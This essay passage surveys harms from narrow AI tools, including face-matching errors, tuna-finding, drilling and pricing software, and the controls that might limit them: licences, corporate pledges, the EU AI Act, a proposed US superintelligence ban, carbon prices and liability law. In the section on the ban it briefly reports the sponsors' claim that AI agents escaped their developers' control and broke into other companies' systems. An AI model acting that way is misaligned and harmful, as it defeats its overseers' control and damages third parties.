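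James Craig, then the city's police chief, blamed poor detective work and said the software would misidentify people 95 to 97 per cent of the time if officers relied on it alone. His figure was a rough estimate, not a test result, but it supports his argument. Investigators who treat a match as an identification will arrest innocent people, most of whom they could have ruled out by treating the match as a weak lead.

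The software was still partly responsible. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST found that many face-matching programs made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. Williams is Black. If its software has this fault, a police force can follow the same procedure for everyone and still wrongly investigate some groups much more often.

Williams sued the city, which agreed in a 2024 settlement to review its earlier cases and to require independent evidence, beyond a face-recognition match, before officers arrest anyone. The settlement let the police keep using the software, but its evidence requirement would probably have prevented Williams's arrest.

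### Finding fish and minerals

Fishing can do harm even when the software works correctly. Tuna boats release floating rafts that attract fish. Sonar buoys attached to the rafts report by satellite how much fish has gathered underneath. Machine-learning models can estimate the weight of tuna from the sonar echoes, and a captain uses the estimate to decide which raft to visit. Scientists use records from the same buoys to estimate how many tuna remain in the ocean, which helps governments set catch limits.

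The effect on the fish depends largely on those limits. Suppose a fleet catches 10 tonnes a day for 200 days, or 2,000 tonnes a year, and better predictions then raise its catch to 15 tonnes a day.

- If the government enforces a limit of 2,000 tonnes, the fleet reaches it after about 133 days. It catches no more fish than before and saves a third of its fuel.
- If there is no limit, the fleet may go on fishing for 200 days and catch 3,000 tonnes. When the stock shrinks, the software can hide the decline for a while by leading boats to the fish that remain.

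When software contributes to overfishing because there is no fishing limit, the harm is a form of harmful optimisation. The institution's part in causing it is easier to measure than in the targeting example, because the same software can save fuel under one rule and cause overfishing under another. Satellite monitoring can help governments enforce a limit, but only if they have set one and are willing to punish boats that ignore it.

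Mining companies use similar models to predict where to drill to find copper for power lines and lithium for batteries. An accurate map of deposits can reduce the number of exploratory holes and the amount of land disturbed. But if the best deposit lies under a protected forest, illegal miners can also use the map to find it. A government could use the map to patrol that area before they arrive, or to redraw the protected boundary and sell the mining rights.

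## What can hold a tool to its purpose

Developers of AI tools have the first chance to prevent harm, because they decide whether to release a tool and on what terms. A government has the same choice with a map of mineral deposits, though it cannot choose who reads the map once it is published. Later, sellers can refuse customers, owners can change the tool's objective, and governments can pass laws or tax the damage. No single control prevents every harm, because a farm that drains its neighbours' wells, an oil company that drills more cheaply and a poacher who reads a wildlife forecast call for different remedies.

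### Access and licences

Developers can release a tool in stages, starting with a website they control. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 3, a version of its protein program that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. In May 2024 it offered the program only through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial use. Scientists complained that they could not check or adapt the program without its code. In November the company published the code and began giving academics the weights on request. The same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone may download and use for any purpose.

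DeepMind limited access partly for commercial reasons, but limits imposed for safety would have had the same weakness, because staged access works only until somebody else builds an equivalent. In this case that took about six months. Such a delay can help if people use it to prepare a defence, but the upgrade to DNA-order screening took ten months.

A developer that runs a tool on its own computers can also check who is using it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests tiers of access based on risk, and compares the limits he wants on public release to those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. Such checks suit protein-design software better than a methane detector, which does more good the more people use it. They also guard only against diversion to another use. An oil company that wants to drill more cheaply will pass any identity check because it is an intended customer.

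Licences can forbid particular uses without limiting who gets the tool. Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with "responsible AI" licences by the end of 2023. Compliance is much harder to measure, since developers rarely see how people use the tools on their own computers. One known breach involved Llama, a family of language models whose weights Meta publishes under a licence that ruled out military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called this unauthorised but could not recall the copy. Days later it gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama, so the limit on military use also depended on Meta's own policy.

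A licence relies on the threat of a lawsuit, which does little to deter a poacher or a foreign army but may deter a large company with a legal department. For example, a developer of software for mapping rock layers could license it for geothermal wells and forbid its use for oil, and most big oil companies would probably comply. Licences could therefore help when a tool would do harm by making a harmful activity cheaper, although an oil company could build its own version.

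### Contracts and pledges

A company that sells a continuing service has more power than one that publishes a model's weights, because it can stop supplying the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft does not normally inspect its customers' data, and it enforced these terms only after the report. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit quickly moved the recordings elsewhere.

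In May 2020, after a critical report from Greenpeace, Google said that it would no longer build custom AI to help companies extract oil and gas. It gave up little, since oil and gas had brought in about $65 million in 2019, less than 1 per cent of its cloud revenue. The pledge did not cover ordinary cloud services, so it allowed the cloud partnership with the oil company Saudi Aramco that Google announced in December 2020.

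In 2022 Microsoft pledged to provide specialised engineering help for extraction only to energy companies that had publicly committed to net zero emissions by 2050. The large American oil companies could meet that condition with targets for their own operations, which leave out the emissions from burning what they sell, the largest part of a barrel's emissions. Chevron plans to use some of the computing from its power project with Microsoft for its own AI, which suggests that the pledge has not ended Microsoft's relationships with oil companies. Neither company has published figures showing whether it turned business away.

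Even a strict pledge has a limited effect if another supplier takes the contract. The ExxonMobil deal would add an estimated 2.7 to 3.4 million tonnes of emissions a year. If Microsoft had refused it, and a rival had an 80 per cent chance of doing the job equally well, the refusal would have prevented an expected 0.5 to 0.7 million tonnes a year, which is still a large amount for one decision. If every major supplier refused, the effect would be several times greater, but each would then have more to gain by accepting the work.

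Pledges are also easy to withdraw. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025.

### Public and non-profit ownership

An owner that doesn't need to make a profit can choose a different objective. Aguirre proposes having governments develop AI under democratic oversight, or having nonprofits develop it, as Mozilla does with its web browser. Weather forecasting already works largely this way. ECMWF's member countries fund it roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and it publishes the weights of its AI model. In October 2025 it made its full catalogue of current forecasts free to reuse.

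Releasing a tool for free greatly increases its use. When the United States sold images from its Landsat satellites, it distributed about 53 a day in the best year. After it made them free in 2008, downloads rose to more than 5,000 a day within a few years. But a public owner that gives a tool to everyone cannot choose who profits from it. Energy traders use ECMWF's forecasts to bet on the price of gas, and oil companies use them to plan work at sea. Google trained its early weather models on ERA5, ECMWF's public record of past weather. Taxpayers have therefore paid for part of a commercial product, though they may still be getting good value, since the private models also improve forecasts.

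Nonprofit owners have less money to recover from failure. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, raised donations for MethaneSAT, a satellite that measured methane over entire oil and gas fields. The satellite launched in March 2024 and lost contact with the ground in June 2025. A nonprofit can contribute more cheaply by writing software for a public body. Open Climate Fix, for example, supplies solar power forecasts to Britain's electricity system operator, which the government bought in 2024. Open Climate Fix's code is open, so power traders can use it too.

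Who owns a tool most directly affects whether it is given a bad objective. A public irrigation service could set its controllers to account for harm to neighbouring wells, which a farmer has little reason to do. But governments do not always want what is best for outsiders. The Norwegian state owns two-thirds of Equinor, which says AI-sharpened images have helped it find more oil and gas, and Israel's targeting systems belong to its army.

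Aguirre also wants AI assistants to owe their users a fiduciary duty, the obligation that a lawyer or trustee has to put a client's interests first. This would protect a farmer from an irrigation adviser that secretly favoured a fertiliser company, but it wouldn't protect the neighbours, because an adviser that met this duty would still tell the farmer to use 8 units of water instead of 5.

### Why a fixed task is easier to regulate

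Many laws and official guidelines regulate AI according to the purpose its maker intends. This works best when a system has only one. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain the reasons with examples from policing. To build a narrow system, developers have to define its task and collect examples with correct answers. That work also allows them to check four things:

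- Accuracy, by counting wrong answers on examples the system has not seen.
- Bias, by comparing the error rates for different groups.
- Explanations, by changing one input at a time to see which ones alter the answer.
- Accountability, by stating what the software contributes and where an official's decision begins.

Suppose a water company tests a leak detector on 1,000 known leaks and it misses 80, or 8 per cent. It misses 24 of the 800 leaks in modern pipes, or 3 per cent, and 56 of the 200 in old pipes, or 28 per cent, so people in older districts get much worse service. The company can discover and correct this because every test case has a right answer.

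A witness statement has no single correct summary. A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, if the model has left out an important fact. Bias can appear in the choice of words, as when a model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and the same behaviour in another group "distressed". A general model can also write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. To check the summary properly, an officer has to read the original statement, so the software saves no time.

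Relins and Birks add that evidence about narrow systems accumulates, because a finding about one face-matching program helps people judge others that do the same task. With a general model, a police force can invent a new use by writing a prompt, so uses can multiply faster than anyone can study them. Narrow systems take data, money and specialist skill to build, which has kept them few enough for auditors to track.

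They recommend that public bodies choose a narrow tool wherever one is feasible and record their reasons when they don't. A product should count as general if any step in it relies on a general model, however specialised it looks. Police forces should stop using general models in operations until researchers have developed tests for specific policing tasks, and an independent national body should oversee the work.

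The contrast is somewhat too sharp. A police force can give a general model a bounded job, such as copying registration numbers from reports into a form, and measure its mistakes on a sample. This test is useful, though the result applies only to that job and that version of the model. Narrow tools also do not guarantee careful oversight. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target was reviewing the output of a narrow system whose accuracy the military had measured.

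Auditing a tool's accuracy also reveals little about whether its task is worth doing. A petrol-pricing program could predict demand very well, treat every district alike and have a clearly responsible owner, yet still keep prices high. Rules based on a fixed task therefore work well for finding faulty tools and detecting when someone has changed a tool's use, but they catch a bad objective only if regulators ask what the tool maximises and at whose expense.

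### The EU's two tracks

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems by their purpose and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for one of a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing or border control. The list also covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it could include software that keeps a gas network at a safe pressure. A system is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage risks, keep records, test the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it.

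The Act deals with diversion by placing the maker's obligations on a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. For example, a shop's customer-ranking program would become high-risk if a police force used it to rank suspects.

The second track covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. Developers must document how they built a model, and they have further duties if it may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These obligations began to apply in August 2025.

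The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how well they work. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Act will leave out several of the most harmful narrow systems. It exempts those used only for military purposes, including targeting software like Israel's. Its list of high-risk uses concentrates on people's safety and rights and does not mention petrol pricing or oil exploration, so a drilling model could help produce millions of extra barrels of oil without being classed as high-risk.

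### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill in the United States would instead set limits based on how broad and capable a system is. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, gives the sponsors' reasons, including several recent cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and broke into other companies' systems.

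*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The text introduced later in the month seems slightly narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must beat people in "most domains or tasks".

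The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

Most narrow tools fall far outside these definitions:

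- The pricing programs that learned to collude in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues had one skill, which was setting a price. Even if each update took 100 operations, two programs learning for 850,000 periods would need about 170 million operations. The threshold for advanced AI is almost 60 million billion times higher.
- A targeting aid that ranks people by their similarity to known militants does not match human abilities in many fields. It can help an army kill thousands of people, but that is a long way from planning the disempowerment of humanity.
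- A drilling model that marks layers of rock does one part of a geologist's job. Companies can train such models with very little computing by the bill's standards. Even AlphaFold needed less than a thousandth of the threshold.

The bill would affect these activities only when companies used general models for them. A landlord whose pricing agent ran on a large new language model might have to wait for the department's approval, but could go back to ordinary pricing software in the meantime.

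Design tools for chemistry and biology may be an exception. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, the ban could cover the drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. But Stan describes another characteristic on the list, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign for the department to watch. A court or the new department would have to decide whether a narrow program with one dangerous skill counts as a precursor to superintelligence.

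The bill therefore targets the loss of control over general systems and does little about the harm narrow tools can do through a bad objective, cheaper oil or a repurposed camera. That fits what its sponsors want. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January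 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has said the United States must win the race to superintelligence.

Critics object to the definition as well as to the policy. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. This is a serious problem because a system that meets the definition would be banned permanently instead of paused temporarily. The leading models of late 2026 match skilled people at many tasks, and a developer can't tell from "a broad range" or "most" which tasks count or how to measure them. The limit of 10²⁵ operations is much clearer, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the system can do.

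The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that a ban would give up medical and economic benefits because of largely speculative risks. For climate and resources, the loss would be smaller than this objection suggests, because weather models, leak detectors and cooling controls could continue. But researchers would lose access to better versions of the general agents that now help them build such tools.

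The think tank also argues that China would carry on and gain a decisive lead. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but some of its critics want such an agreement before any mandatory pause at home. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies support the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

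### Changing what is profitable

Prices can correct a bad objective without anyone inspecting the software. If the government charged the farm for its neighbours' losses, the same profit-seeking water controller would stop at 5 units instead of 8, provided someone could measure how much the farm pumped.

A carbon price can also offset the savings when AI makes oil extraction cheaper. Suppose AI saves an oil company $4 a barrel, and each barrel causes 432 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. A charge of about $9 a tonne would cancel the saving, and $80 a tonne would add about $35 to the cost of a barrel. But the charge has to apply wherever people burn the oil. A country that taxes only emissions within its borders has little effect on the oil it exports. Carbon prices also weaken the rebound effect, in which cheaper deliveries lead to more driving, because they make the extra driving more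 expensive.

Carbon prices have worked reasonably well where governments have tried them. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed studies of 21 schemes and found that they had cut emissions by 5 to 21 per cent, or 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the World Bank calculated in 2025 that carbon prices covered only about 28 per cent of global emissions, and most were far below the $308 a tonne that nearly eliminated AI's added emissions in the Alpines' simulation. Voters often dislike carbon prices. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and Canada ended its charge on consumers' fuel in 2025.

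Charging for pollution can also make a neglected tool useful. In 2022 the US Congress created a charge on methane from large oil and gas sites that leaked more than a set amount, starting at $900 a tonne. A company leaking one excess tonne an hour would have owed $21,600 a day, so it would have had good reason to act on a satellite alert about the leak. In 2025, before any payment was due, Congress postponed the charge until 2034.

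Liability law can make a tool's maker pay for harm after it happens. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury or damaged property caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. This gives makers of pump controllers and self-driving cars a reason to test them well. It does not help someone who paid too much rent because of pricing software, since the directive excludes purely financial losses and the software was not defective. It is also poorly suited to climate damage, because nobody can trace a particular flood to the oil that one drilling model helped to produce.

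Competition law covers financial losses, and American courts can award victims three times what they lost. If a company's gain equals its customers' loss, triple damages remove the profit from collusion only when the company has more than a one in three chance of paying them. Settlements are usually much smaller than triple damages, so the chance has to be higher.

The conduct also has to be illegal. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because the hotels had not agreed to share confidential information or follow the software's recommendations. That year New York passed a law against rent-setting software that coordinates competing landlords, which RealPage has challenged in court. The law prohibits one harmful way of pursuing profit, but a landlord can still use a profit-seeking program that learns from the landlord's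 own vacancies.
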